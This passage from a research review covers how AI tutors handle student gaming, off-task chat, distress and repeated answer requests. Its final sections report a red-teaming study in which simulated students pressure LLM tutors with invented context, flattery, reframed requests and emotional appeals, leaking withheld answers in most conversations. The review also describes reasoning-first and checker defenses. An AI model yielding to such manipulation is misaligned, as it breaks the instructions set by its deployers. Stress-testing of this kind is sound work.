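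Koedinger and colleagues think students might have learned not to game and kept the habit after the feedback disappeared. Both groups might also have gamed less for reasons unrelated to the feedback, such as shorter sessions, which gave scores less time to build up. The classes were not assigned at random, and some teachers asked for the timeline. The experiment also changed the warnings and the timeline together and did not measure learning, so it offers little support for either one.

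### Progress charts between problems

Students may dislike feedback partly because it interrupts them in the middle of a problem. Koedinger and colleagues compare Scooter with ProgressTips, which Arroyo and colleagues tested in a geometry tutor in 2007. ProgressTips appeared only between problems and showed a simple chart of the student's progress, with suggestions and encouragement.

Students who received ProgressTips learned more and had better attitudes toward mathematics and the software. Students in general became less engaged the longer they used the tutor, but those who saw the charts and tips tended to re-engage afterward.

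ProgressTips did not reduce gaming, however. According to Arroyo, students changed how they gamed instead, though Koedinger and colleagues cite a personal communication for this, not a published result. A developer who judged ProgressTips by the amount of gaming would have rejected a program that helped students learn.

The timing could explain why students accepted ProgressTips better than Scooter, as Koedinger and colleagues suggest. But ProgressTips also encouraged students and showed them their own progress, while Scooter frowned and added work. An experiment would need to give the same message at different moments to separate these explanations.

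### Advice on using help

Some students who click through hints may not know a better way to use them. Roll and colleagues tried to teach them one by adding the Help Tutor to a geometry version of the Cognitive Tutor. In the geometry tutor, students who asked for help went to the last hint 82% of the time, yet students who made several mistakes on a step often avoided asking.

The Help Tutor compared each student action with a detailed set of rules. Under these rules, students should ask for help when a step is unfamiliar, when they don't know what to do, or when they cannot fix a mistake, and they should take their time over hints. The researchers first wrote a rule against all fast answers, then removed part of it when they found in the logs that students who answered quickly on familiar steps learned a lot. When a student broke a rule, the program gave advice such as "Try to slow down"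 or suggested asking for a hint.

*Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) describes two classroom studies, the first with 58 students. The second study added lessons on using help, which included short videos. It also added exercises in which students predicted whether they could apply a new theorem and then checked their prediction.

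Students followed more of the rules for good use of help while the Help Tutor was advising them. In the second study, the improvement carried over to new material in the tutor during the month after the advice stopped. But in both studies, these students learned no more geometry than those who used the ordinary tutor.

Many students seem to have complied with the advice without adopting it. While the Help Tutor was running, their first action on each new step, before any advice appeared, was no better than that of other students. They could explain how to use help well but did no better on a paper test that offered hints. In interviews, students often agreed with the advice but disliked receiving it. The Help Tutor never praised good choices, so students got feedback from it only when they had done something wrong.

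The tutor's scoring may have undermined the Help Tutor's advice. Only the first action on each step counted toward the estimate of a student's knowledge, so the tutor penalized a wrong guess no more than a hint request and gave full credit for a lucky guess. Under those rules, guessing before asking for a hint was a sensible choice despite the advice. Developers should check whether a tutor's scoring rewards guessing before having it advise students to stop.

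### Explanations as part of the problem

Students can easily ignore advice because they can finish the problem without it. Koedinger and colleagues describe a geometry tutor in which students had to name the theorem behind each step. They could type the name or choose it from a glossary, and they had to get it right before moving to the next problem. The requirement applied to everyone, so the tutor didn't need to detect gaming.

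In an experiment that gave both groups equal time, students who named the theorems did only half as many of the usual calculation steps as the others, but did as well on those steps in the post-test. They were better at giving reasons and at recognizing problems that did not contain enough information to solve. Students who judge angles by how they look can easily get such problems wrong.

The tutor's feedback on the explanations seems to matter. When another version asked students to explain in their own words but gave no feedback, students largely ignored the request. A later version that gave feedback helped students write better explanations. An LLM tutor can respond to free text more easily than those systems could, so asking for a short explanation is a natural way to return to a skipped step.

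None of these experiments tested explanations as a response to gaming, and a student can game an explanation too, by trying each theorem in a menu. The comparison does suggest that advice often fails because students can finish the task without following it. In a review of only four systems, Koedinger and colleagues noticed that students gained most when the desired behavior was part of completing the task.

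### Alerting the teacher

A teacher can find out in a few seconds whether the student is bored, lost or in a hurry, which a detector cannot do. *Measuring Student Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2007) describes an early tool that showed teachers each student's activity as it happened. Scooter and the ASSISTments timeline did the same for any teacher who walked past the screen.

Holstein, McLaren and Aleven ran a much stronger test in *Student Learning Benefits of a Mixed-Reality Teacher Awareness Tool in AI-Enhanced Classrooms* (2018). Teachers wore smart glasses that showed live information about students using an intelligent tutoring system, including signs that they were struggling or misusing the software. The experiment, with 286 middle-school students and eight teachers in 18 classes, compared the full alerts with a simpler monitoring tool and with ordinary use of the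 tutor.

Students learned more when their teacher had the full alerts than in the other two conditions. The gap between students with weaker and stronger prior knowledge also tended to narrow. Students learned less with the simpler tool, so the benefit probably came from the information rather than the novelty of the glasses.

The alerts covered several kinds of difficulty, so the result does not show how much the gaming warnings contributed. Most of the benefit could have come from reaching students who were stuck and had not asked for help. Eight teachers are also too few to show how well alerts would work for a teacher who is less willing to move around the room.

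An alert to the teacher works best if it describes what the student did, such as "opened the last hint on five of the last six problems." This shows the teacher where to look, whereas the label "gaming" invites an accusation. When a student is working at home with no teacher present, the alert has to become a short report for the next lesson.

### A graded sequence of responses

These results suggest that an LLM tutor should start with responses that do little harm to a student if the detector is wrong, and do more only if the pattern continues. No study has tested the whole sequence below, and the evidence for its parts comes mostly from intelligent tutoring systems.

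1. **Make the current step easier to attempt.** After one suspicious message, the tutor should ask a smaller question or give a clearer hint, without mentioning gaming. If a student has typed 5, 6 and 7 as solutions to 3(2x − 5) = 9, the tutor might ask what 3 times 2x is. This step is an inference from the number of false alarms.

2. **Return briefly to a skipped step.** If the student obtained 6x − 15 = 9 without doing any of the work, the tutor can ask where the 15 came from, or ask the student to expand 4(x − 3). A correct reply should end the matter at once. If the reply is wrong, the tutor should explain the step and then try a simpler question. Scooter's exercises give this step some support, though the Philippine study did not confirm their benefit. The geometry experiments give better evidence for explanations with feedback, but as a routine part of the work. Making the question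 replace a later one, so that the assignment gets no longer, is an inference from the study of unfinished assignments.

3. **Show the student the pattern between problems.** When the same thing has happened on several problems, the tutor can describe it and offer a choice: "On the last four problems you went to the full solution first. Would an example help, or would you rather try an easier one?" ProgressTips offers evidence that charts and encouragement between problems can improve learning, though not that they reduce gaming. Putting the message into conversation and adding a choice are inferences. The tutor should also mention problems that the student did alone, because the Help Tutor commented only on mistakes and students disliked it.

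4. **Tell the teacher.** If the pattern lasts for several sessions, or if the student keeps failing the short questions in step 2, the tutor should send the teacher a description with a few examples. Students should know in advance that the tutor can do this. The experiment with smart glasses supports live alerts in a classroom. Whether a written report the next day works as well is unknown.

A student who has just answered a step 2 question correctly should go back to normal treatment, with full access to hints. Otherwise a false alarm on Monday could still affect the help the student gets on Friday.

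The sequence leaves out angry expressions and generic warnings because neither has been shown to improve learning. Also, if an LLM tutor expressed disappointment, it might well feel more personal to the student than a cartoon dog's frown.

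## Responding to off-task talk while keeping rapport

Brief off-task talk does little harm to a student's learning, so the tutor's response should disrupt the student as little as possible. Baker gave similar advice in the 2007 paper on off-task behavior. A heavy-handed response irritates students who are off task, and it is even more irritating to those who were working all along. It may also push students from chatting into gaming the tutor, as in Baker's example of the loud alarm.

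Baker suggested three gentler responses:

- have students monitor their own on-task and off-task behavior
- give a student who goes off task more challenging work
- reward students who solve problems correctly and quickly without gaming

Baker did not test any of these approaches. Self-monitoring has the best support, because it had already reduced off-task behavior in ordinary classrooms. The ProgressTips charts used a similar idea in software, and students tended to re-engage after seeing them.

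Harder work suits a student who is bored by easy work, but a tutor can't assume that a student who is chatting finds the work too easy. Baker found little relationship between what students knew and how much they went off task. Rewarding speed is even riskier, because it gives students a new reason to game, depends on a detector to catch those who do, and puts slow readers at a disadvantage.

### A polite offer of help

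*Educational Software for Off-Task Behavior* (Hughes, 2010), an undergraduate project supervised by Baker, describes a gentle response in detail. It gives the cartoon dog Scooter the added role of responding to off-task students. Hughes ruled out sounds and pop-ups because they annoy students. Hughes also rejected a separate character for off-task students, because students would notice that it appeared only when the software classified them as off task, and might come to distrust the tutor.

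In the design, when a student has been inactive for a while, Scooter's window slowly grows and Scooter asks, "Do you need any help?" A student who clicks yes gets a hint and an offer of more, while one who clicks no goes back to the problem. If nobody responds, the rest of the screen eventually goes blank and Scooter asks, "Are you still there?"

Hughes then considered how this would work for five imagined students.

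| Why the student is inactive | What the design achieves |
|---|---|
| Struggling with the problem | The student gets an offer of help at the right time |
| Getting help from the teacher | The student can decline the offer or ignore it |
| Talking with a classmate | The student has an excuse to end the conversation, but may not use it |
| Surfing the web | The student probably doesn't see the offer |
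| Unwilling to use the tutor | Little changes unless a teacher notices the blank screen |

The offer works best for the first two students, who were not off task. Hughes had to break the rule against pop-ups to reach the student surfing the web. A message, similar to the loud alarm Baker warned against, would cover the browser and return every five to ten seconds until the student closed the browser or a teacher typed a password.

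Hughes never tried the design with students and ran out of time to check whether the off-task detector worked. The scenarios still help in deciding what to expect. An offer of help does almost no harm when the detector is wrong, but it won't get a student who doesn't want to work back on task, so the tutor needs a teacher to do that.

Even friendly messages can come too often. In *Development of an Affect-Sensitive Agent for Aplusix*, Andallaza and Rodrigo tested this with Grimace, an animated character in an algebra tutor. Grimace used a student's time and number of steps to classify the student as engaged, confused or bored, and responded with encouragement. They randomly assigned 90 students in Metro Manila, aged 12 to 14, to use the tutor alone, with an eager Grimace or with a more restrained one. When it classified students as engaged, the eager version intervened 82% of the time and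 the restrained version 25%.

All three groups learned about the same amount. Students rated the restrained version slightly higher on all eight survey statements, but no single difference was significant. The researchers found a significant difference only when they compared the eight averages together. That test overstates the evidence because the same students responded to all eight statements, so a few who liked Grimace could have raised every average. The study gives weak support for interrupting less and no support for expecting encouragement alone to raise scores.

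### When a break might help

A tutor may not need to end every spell of off-task behavior, because some breaks may help students recover. Baker, Moore and colleagues (2011), in *The Dynamics between Student Affect and Behavior Occurring Outside of Educational Software*, observed undergraduates using a virtual chemistry laboratory in class. Students were often bored while off task but less likely to be bored afterward. *Affect Dynamics Modeling* (2012), a student report on what seems to be the same data, adds that students were more likely to concentrate after talking about the chemistry.

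These results differ from those of earlier laboratory studies in the United States and classroom studies in the Philippines, where students who became bored tended to stay bored. In his retrospective, Baker suggests that students in American classrooms use off-task behavior to escape boredom, but says that the finding needs replication. The finding also concerns boredom rather than learning, so a student could return less bored but still have missed the practice.

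*Considering Alternate Futures to Classify Off-Task Behavior as Emotion Self-Regulation* (Sabourin, Rowe and colleagues, 2013) also looked at frustration and confusion. The participants were 400 eighth-graders playing Crystal Island, a game in which students learn microbiology by investigating a disease outbreak. Every seven minutes, the game prompted students to choose one of seven words for how they felt. The researchers counted students as off task when they did things that could not help solve the mystery, such as climbing onto roofs or playing with cacti.

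Frustrated students who went off task were most likely to say they were focused at the next report, while those who kept working were most likely to say they were bored. The pattern was the opposite for confused students, who were most likely to become focused if they kept working and bored if they went off task.

One explanation is that a frustrated student needs a rest, while a confused student is close to working something out and loses track of it by leaving. But the students chose whether to take a break, and those who can calm themselves down may also be the ones who know when to stop for a minute. If so, telling other students to take a break would not help them. The move from frustration to focus after a break appeared mainly among students who learned more than average, which fits this explanation, though that difference was not statistically significant.

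Students who spent more time off task learned less overall (a correlation of −0.18), although some breaks may have helped. Sabourin and colleagues tried to separate helpful breaks from wasteful ones by using a statistical model of students' feelings to predict how each student would have felt without the break. This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but the predictions depend on the model's accuracy. An experiment that offered breaks to randomly chosen students would be a better test.

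*Emotions in Action* (Zambrano, Ocumpaugh and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of the same game, points to a different conclusion about frustration. The researchers used automatic detectors to estimate the feelings of 122 middle-school students every 20 seconds. Students who wandered around outdoors while frustrated tended to learn less (correlation −0.26). Those who stayed idle inside a building tended to learn more (0.23), although this was only marginally significant.

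The two studies may not contradict each other. Zambrano and colleagues separated pausing near the work from wandering away from it, whereas the earlier study grouped many kinds of off-task play together. A student who stands still in the virtual laboratory may be thinking about the evidence. This distinction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, because none of the 175 correlations Zambrano and colleagues ran remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

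In *Does the Length of Time Off-Task Matter?*, a student project, Roberge and Rojas (2012) tested whether long breaks harm learning and short ones don't, using data from 186 students who had used the scatterplot lesson. Students who were off task for an extra 10% of the time scored about four percentage points lower on the post-test, after allowing for their pre-test scores. The researchers then used Baker's detector to count each student's short and long breaks, dividing them at 66 seconds, and found that neither count predicted learning.

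This result does not show that short and long breaks do equal harm, because the detector may have been too inaccurate at timing individual breaks. The total number of breaks it found did not predict learning either, although the observers' estimates of off-task time did.

A tutor can reasonably let a short break pass, especially after a student has become frustrated with a problem. If a student seems confused, a clearer hint is a better first response than a break. The evidence is too weak for a tutor to prescribe breaks, and students who want one can usually take it without being told to.

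### Tutors that make small talk

In a chat, a student can go off task by talking to the tutor about something else, and the tutor then has to join in or decline. Researchers studied social talk by tutoring characters well before language models made such talk easy to generate.

*Off-task Engagement in a Teachable Agent based Math Game* (Tärning, Haake and Gulz, 2011) describes an experiment by Gulz, Haake and Silvervarg with 80 Swedish students aged 12 to 14. The students played an arithmetic game in which they taught a character called a teachable agent. One group could also chat with the agent by typing during three-minute breaks between rounds. The first three chats were compulsory, but students could skip later ones or leave them early. The other group had no chat, but could rest by watching the agent play against the computer.

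In *How do learners respond to pedagogical agents that deliver social-oriented non-task messages?* (Veletsianos, 2012), the agent itself brought up other subjects. The study compared a tutorial that stuck to the task with versions that included some or more off-task comments.

An agent's tone can matter as much as what it talks about. *Using Qualitative Data from Targeted Interviews to Inform Rapid AIED Development* (Ocumpaugh, Hutt and colleagues, 2021) describes interviews with sixth-graders while they used Betty's Brain, another program in which students teach a character. Its mentor, Mr. Davis, began some messages with "Hmph," which many students took as an insult. The developers changed it to "Hmm" and added seven messages with hints and three with encouragement. The same 99 students used the new version two months later for a different topic.

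| What changed | Effect on learning | Effect on liking |
|---|---|---|
| Chat during breaks (Tärning and colleagues) | Students taught the agent somewhat better (p = 0.07) | Students rated the game somewhat higher (p = 0.07), but low achievers did not |
| Some unrelated comments (Veletsianos) | No significant effect | No significant effect on ratings of the agent's ability to interact |
| More unrelated comments (Veletsianos) | Significantly worse | Significantly lower ratings of that ability |
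| Politer wording, with more hints and encouragement (Ocumpaugh and colleagues) | Unclear, because the topic also changed | Average rating rose from 2.10 to 2.83 out of 5 |

The Swedish result is encouraging, but it is based on the agent's performance in the game, not on an unassisted test of the students. Both effects could also be due to chance. In Veletsianos's study, students found the unrelated comments memorable but distracting, and the task-only version efficient but impersonal. The two studies suggest that small talk does less harm between problems than in the middle of one. But the programs differed in many other ways, and the Swedish students could end the later chats.

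The Betty's Brain study can't separate the effect of politeness from that of help, because most of the new messages contained hints. Students also knew the program better the second time. Those whose opinion of Mr. Davis improved most also learned more in the second topic (a correlation of 0.37), but students may like a mentor better when the work is going well. The interviews are more convincing than the ratings, because students said directly that "Hmph" upset them.

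Rudeness doesn't always put students off. Ocumpaugh and colleagues cite research in which students responded well to tutors that made sarcastic remarks, including to struggling students. However, most research on politeness in tutoring has involved older teenagers and adults. Teasing can be a sign of closeness among friends, but a tutor that has just met a student has no such friendship, and a joke may sound like contempt to a student who is already failing. A tutor can accept teasing from a student without returning it.

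### The students who kept chatting

Tärning and colleagues also read the chat logs to find out why low achievers chatted more than other students but did not like the game any better with the chat. They rated how engaged 30 students were in their conversations and found 43 occasions when a student had clearly lost interest and was, for example, repeating a single word or typing nonsense.

High achievers left the chat or skipped the next one on 18 of 22 such occasions. Low achievers never left early, and on 8 of 11 occasions they carried on with the chat and started the next one. These 11 occasions came from at most six students, so the difference may not hold for others.

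If it does hold, the students who most need practice may spend the most time in optional chats they aren't enjoying, because they don't use the button that would end them. A tutor should therefore end small talk itself after a message or two and make it easy to get back to the problem. It shouldn't treat a long conversation as proof that the student wanted one.

In the logs, more than a third of the students also started talking about the mathematics game on their own, asking the agent whether it found the game hard or thought it had learned much. High, middle and low achievers all did this. A social conversation can lead back to the work without the tutor forcing it.

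### Three ways to answer an off-topic message

These studies used scripted or limited characters, and none compared different replies to a student who changes the subject. Their results can still help a developer choose among the main options for an LLM tutor. Suppose a student who is solving 3(2x − 5) = 9 writes, "Did you see the game last night?"

The tutor could refuse to engage by replying, "I can only help with mathematics." This is quick and makes the tutor's purpose clear, but it treats a friendly remark as a breach of the rules. It works even less well for a message such as "this is so boring," which looks off topic but is a complaint about the lesson that a refusal would leave unanswered.

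The tutor should reply briefly and return to the problem in the same message. If a student asks whether it watched the football game, it could write, "No, I'm a program, so I don't watch games. I hope it was a good one! What do you get when you multiply 3 by 2x?" The tutor's only question should be about the mathematics, because asking who won would invite another message about football. It also shouldn't pretend to have watched the game, which would make the reply warmer but dishonest.

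The tutor could connect the student's interest to the task by turning the equation into a story about tickets. A student buys two tickets for each of three games, with $5 off at every game, and pays $9 in all. If x is the price of one ticket, this is 3(2x − 5) = 9, and each ticket costs $4. The story helps with the common mistake of writing 6x − 5 = 9, because the discount applies at all three games and totals $15, not $5.

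Connecting a student's off-task remark to the lesson is worthwhile when it helps explain something. Otherwise it adds reading, and lessons with more irrelevant text tended to confuse students. It can also feel like a trick, and a student who gets a word problem every time they mention football may stop sharing things with the tutor.

A brief reply is the best default. It takes a few seconds, suits a greeting or a joke, and respects the student's wish to be treated as a person. Connecting the student's message to the task is a good second choice when it fits the mathematics. The tutor should refuse only requests it can't meet, such as writing an essay for another class, and should say what it can do instead.

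If the student keeps changing the subject, the tutor should stop redirecting them and ask why. It could write, "We can take two minutes, try a different problem, or go over the part that's annoying you. Which would help?" This gives the student some control and may reveal whether the problem is boredom, confusion or something else. A student using the tutor voluntarily at home can also stop for the day, and the tutor should accept that without pleading. In class, the teacher has decided how to use the time, so the tutor can offer a choice of problems but can't offer to end the lesson.

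A tutor that responds well will still get some requests for jokes and raps, as Khanmigo did in Tennessee. Preventing all of them would require a much stricter tutor and would probably save little learning time.

### When a student writes about distress or danger

Some off-topic messages are far more important than the lesson. If a student writes about self-harm, abuse, a threat from a classmate or being afraid to go home, the tutor should stop teaching. Replying briefly and returning to the lesson would suit a remark about football, but here it would make the student feel that nobody is listening.

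None of the tutoring studies discussed above examined such messages, so the following advice rests on the likely harm from each kind of mistake. A tutor should be slow to act on suspected gaming, because a false alarm can insult a student and a missed case does little harm. Missing a student in distress could lead to a death, so the tutor should act on much weaker evidence of distress than of gaming.

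As an invented example, suppose that 20 of 100,000 messages describe real distress or danger, and that a classifier catches 18 of them but also flags 0.5% of all other messages. It would flag about 518 messages, and only 3% of those would be real cases, far too few to justify restricting hints. But a trained member of staff could reasonably read about 29 messages to find each student in trouble, and the two missed cases are a greater worry than the time spent reading.

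Because most flags would be false, the tutor's first reply has to suit both students who are in distress and students who aren't. "I can't do this anymore" might refer to algebra. The tutor could answer, "That sounds hard. Do you mean this problem, or is something else going on?" If the message already makes the distress clear, the tutor shouldn't ask the student to explain it again. It should respond to what the student wrote, encourage them to talk to an adult they trust, and give the number of a crisis line or the emergency services if the danger is immediate.

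The tutor can't handle the matter alone, so the school has to decide several things before students start using it:

- **Who receives the alert.** This should be a member of staff with training in child protection. An automatic message to a parent could put a student at risk if the student has written about harm at home.
- **How quickly someone will read it.** A report for the next lesson is fast enough for gaming, but not for this. If nobody is on duty at night, the tutor must say so and direct the student to a service that is open.
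- **What students know in advance.** The tutor should never promise to keep a secret. Students should learn before their first session that staff may see messages about danger.
- **What the school keeps.** Deleting chat text soon after labeling protects privacy in ordinary cases. Here the responsible person needs the student's exact words, with access limited to those who have to act on them.

Telling students about alerts may make some of them less willing to write about their problems, but a student who confides in the tutor and then discovers that a teacher has read the message may not confide in anyone again. When the student returns to the lesson, the tutor should let them decide whether to mention what happened.

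### Keeping a friendly tutor from becoming a companion

A student who finds the tutor kind and always available may start coming to it for company. This risk probably grows with the tutor's ability to hold a conversation, but Filipino students who used Scooter and students who used Grimace credited even these much simpler programs with caring about them. Students rated Grimace's two versions 5.3 and 5.5 out of 6 on the statement that it genuinely cared about their learning, although the program measured only how long they took and how many steps they used.

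Believing that the tutor cares may help a student keep trying. This belief becomes a problem if the student works less, sees less of other people, or relies on the tutor for advice it can't safely give. This harm would be hard to see in the usual engagement figures, because a lonely student who chats every evening looks like a very engaged user.

Developers can limit this risk while keeping the tutor friendly. The tutor can remember that a student struggles with negative numbers without remembering who they argued with. It can answer a personal remark kindly, but it shouldn't bring up personal subjects, claim to have missed the student, or try to delay a goodbye. When a student wants to talk at length about something other than the work, the tutor can suggest talking to a friend, a relative or a school counselor.

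The tutor can also suggest that students ask each other for help with the work. In the chemistry classes, students were more likely to be concentrating after talking about the subject. For example, the tutor can say, "Compare your second line with your neighbor's," which gives a sociable student someone to talk to and keeps both students on the equation.

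## Handling repeated requests for the answer

A student who keeps asking for the answer is already talking about the work, so the tutor has to decide how much to reveal rather than steer them back to it. Language models often reveal answers they have been instructed to withhold when a student presses them, but fairly simple defenses prevent most of this. A tutor that never reveals the answer can still teach badly, because some students who ask for it would learn more from seeing it explained.

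### When to give the answer

Koedinger and Aleven named the underlying problem the assistance dilemma in 2007. A tutor that gives too much help does the thinking for the student, and one that gives too little leaves the student stuck. Koedinger and Aleven expected neither side of the debate between direct instruction and discovery learning to be right. *Assistance dilemma*, a summary of their view by the research center LearnLab, explains that the best amount of help depends on what the student is supposed to learn and how much of it they already know.

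A student who has never multiplied out parentheses usually learns more from a worked example, which shows a complete solution with the reason for each step, than from questions about a method they haven't learned. In experiments with tutoring systems, students who also studied examples learned more efficiently than students who only solved problems with the tutor. The advantage shrinks as students gain skill, because someone who can already do most of the steps needs to practice them.

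Seeing the whole solution is not always enough, though. VanLehn (2007) describes a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which tutors taught young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most when the tutor gave them just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly put the puzzle together and asked the child to do the same, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". Showing everything can work in algebra, probably because a student can reread a worked example and compare it with their own attempt, while a child watching a puzzle demonstration has to remember every move.

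The most important thing is whether the student gets a method along with the answer. If the problem is 3(2x − 5) = 9, replying only "x = 4" doesn't help the student solve the next equation. Explaining why the 3 multiplies both terms, then working through 6x − 15 = 9 and 6x = 24, gives the student a method to try on a new problem.

In their university AI course, Lee and Park found that after the model solved a task outright, the student's most common next message was a request to write something else (29.7%). After the model explained an approach that the student still had to apply, the most common next message was a question about a concept (40.5%). The type of reply may not have caused this difference, because curious students may have asked questions that drew explanations.

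This research suggests withholding an answer when the student already knows enough to reach it, or when the answer counts toward a grade. Other requests call for something else:

- A student with no method should see a similar problem worked out, then return to the original.
- A student who has made several real attempts at ungraded practice should get the missing step with its reason, then a new problem on the same skill.
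- A student who has finished and wants to check should hear whether the answer is right.
- A student revising from old exam papers may need full solutions to study.

Students may often ask for the answer because they are revising for an exam. In Kobler and colleagues' data, 59.7% of a semester's use of the strict biochemistry tutor fell in a single exam week. A tutor that treats every request that week as an attempt to avoid learning will often be wrong.

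### Does withholding improve learning?

The Turkish trial is the best evidence for withholding answers, but it did not test withholding alone. GPT Tutor's hints also drew on input from teachers, which could also have protected students from the lower exam scores.

A newer trial, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found no learning benefit. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich randomly assigned 452 programming students to do a 90-minute Java exercise with unrestricted ChatGPT, with a tutor called Iris that gave partial help, or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise. On a supervised test without AI, the Iris group gained 0.07 standard deviations less than the group with no AI, and the ChatGPT group gained 0.01 less.

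Both differences are close to zero, but the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. The analysis covered only 275 of the 452 students, or about 90 per group, and a single session gives students little time to start relying on answers.

Free access to answers may also make people give up sooner. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants practiced fractions with ChatGPT and could ask it for hints, answers or solutions. They persisted less and did worse when they had to work alone. Their pay did not depend on how many problems they got right, so they had less reason to extract answers than a student with homework due.

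Some purpose-built tutors have done well with real students. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a randomized study in undergraduate physics in which a carefully designed AI tutor produced larger immediate gains than active-learning classes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in British classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching, and approved most of its messages. Students helped by LearnLM answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for students helped by a human tutor alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

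Neither result shows that withholding answers was the reason. Showing that would take an experiment comparing two versions of the same tutor, one that gives full solutions and one that doesn't. Until someone runs one in several subjects, the main evidence for withholding answers is the harm that unrestricted answers did in Turkey.

### How often tutors give way

If a developer decides that a tutor should withhold an answer, the tutor has to keep withholding it when the student objects. Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested this in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, using 240 mathematics word problems, 60 from each of four difficulty levels. Each tutor had the correct answer and instructions to guide the student without revealing it. A simulated student then sent prewritten messages that applied one of six kinds of pressure. The table gives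 the average results for six tutor models.

| Kind of pressure | What the student does | Conversations in which the tutor gave the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading context | Invents a reason why revealing the answer is necessary or good teaching | 74% |
| Personal influence | Uses praise, trust or friendliness | 67% |
| Reshaped request | Makes the answer seem a small part of a reasonable request | 66% |
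| Deliberate wrong answer | Gives a false answer to draw a correction | 64% |
| Direct demand | Insists on the answer | 50% |
| Emotional pressure | Expresses distress or urgency | 47% |

The averages hide large differences between models. The open model Qwen-32B gave the answer in only 6% of conversations with direct demands but in 71% of those with misleading context. A developer who tested it only with direct demands would have thought it was safe.

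These rates are probably higher than they would be with most real students, because the simulated student kept going for so long. When tutors gave way to emotional pressure, it took an average of 9.7 exchanges, or about 19 messages, while conversations with the strict biochemistry tutor averaged 14.5 messages in total. Misleading context worked after an average of 5.1 exchanges, which a determined student could easily reach.

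Training a model to teach made it take longer to give students the answer, but did not make it less likely to give it. TutorRL-7B is a version of Qwen-7B that its developers trained to guide students instead of solving problems for them. Both models gave the answer in about 75% of conversations, but TutorRL-7B took 7.8 exchanges on average to do so, compared with 5.5 for Qwen-7B. The delay might help a student who uses the extra hints, but nobody measured whether it does.

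### Hints that are too transparent

GPT-5 did much better. Against the most effective simulated student in the study, it revealed the answer on only 11 of the 240 problems (4.58%). Newer models may do better still.

GPT-5 sometimes gave hints that left students almost nothing to work out. In one conversation, it said the answer was a whole number in a narrow range, such as between 9 and 11. Zhao and colleagues did not count this as leakage because the tutor never stated the answer.

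*EduFair-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for tutors, defines leakage more strictly. A reply counts if it gives part of the answer, a nearly equivalent form of it, or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to find. For 2 × 12, the reply "20 + 4" counts, and the range hint probably would too.

The stricter rule can penalize useful hints. If a student is stuck on 3(2x − 5) = 9, telling them that 3 × 2x = 6x reveals an intermediate result, so it could count as leakage, but it may also be exactly the help they need. A narrower definition misses hints that leave the student nothing to work out. Developers therefore need to check what the student still had to do after each hint, as well as whether the tutor stated the answer.

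### Simulated students who solved the problem

Zhao and colleagues found that testing with simulated students can make a tutor look much safer than it is. They told Qwen-7B, which had no special training, to extract the answer during a live conversation, but it often followed the tutor's hints and solved the problem instead.

The researchers then trained the same model on simulated conversations about 1,000 other problems, in which the student used all six kinds of pressure. After training, it rarely solved anything itself.

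| Tutor | Untrained student solved the problem | Tutor gave the answer to the untrained student | Tutor gave the answer to the trained student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 64% | 10% | 34% |
| Qwen-32B | 75% | 4% | 70% |
| Qwen-7B | 61% | 14% | 82% |

Each conversation ended as soon as either side stated the answer, so the tutor could no longer leak it once the student had solved the problem. This explains only part of the gap, because Qwen-32B leaked the answer in 4% of all conversations with the untrained student and in about 16% of those the student did not solve, still far below 70%. The untrained student was also bad at persuasion and often cooperated when it should have pressed harder.

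It solved easy problems more often than hard ones. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, it solved 47% of the hardest quarter of problems and 78% of the easiest quarter. A developer who tests with easy problems will therefore get an especially reassuring result.

The trained student is a better stress test, but it isn't realistic either. Real students sometimes accept a hint, and the tutor succeeds when a student demands the answer but then solves the problem. The 70% figure shows what can happen under sustained pressure, but it doesn't predict how often a class would get answers out of Qwen-32B.

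### Two defenses

Zhao and colleagues also tested two ways to strengthen a tutor without retraining it. In the first, the tutor must write a plan for guiding the student before it replies. This gives the tutor a chance to detect that a friendly or official-sounding message is still a request for the answer.

In the second approach, the tutor writes a draft and a separate checker looks for the answer in it. If the checker finds it, another model rewrites the draft before the student sees anything. The checker has a much narrower job than the tutor, which must also be helpful, correct and polite.

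Both defenses worked very well for most tutors. The table shows how often each tutor gave the answer to the trained simulated student.

| Tutor | No defense | Reasoning before the reply | Checking and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |

Without a defense, Qwen-72B leaked more than Qwen-32B, so a tutor still needs a defense even if it uses a bigger model. The weak results for Qwen-7B suggest that a small model may be unable to reason well about its reply or remove an answer cleanly.

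The study may slightly overstate how well checking and rewriting works. It appears to use the same kind of checker in the defense and in the scoring, so if the checker missed a leak, the tutor could send it and the scoring could miss it too. Reasoning first does not have this weakness, and it worked at least as well here.

Leakage was harder to prevent on coding tasks. With Qwen-7B as the tutor, reasoning first cut leakage from 88% to 41% on coding tasks, but from 88% to 10% on multiple-choice questions. The tutor often began with guidance, then gave an outline of the program, then pieces of code, and finally combined the pieces into a working solution. A checker for code should therefore compare each draft with everything the tutor has already revealed.

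A low leakage rate does not show whether a tutor is useful, since a program that answered every message with "Keep trying!" would never leak an answer. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the quality of the hints or how often a defended tutor refused reasonable help, such as confirming a correct answer. Both defenses could therefore have made the tutors more evasive without this appearing in the tables.

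### Setting the amount of help in advance

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a system that does measure one cost of excessive caution. The tutor serves two university courses on data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a program. It offers eight levels of help:

1. Encourage the student without adding information.
2. Restate or clarify the problem.
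3. Point to the relevant idea or course material.
4. Ask a leading question about the next step.
5. Describe the approach in words.
6. Work through a different problem.
7. Outline the program with its key lines left blank.
8. Show the full solution.

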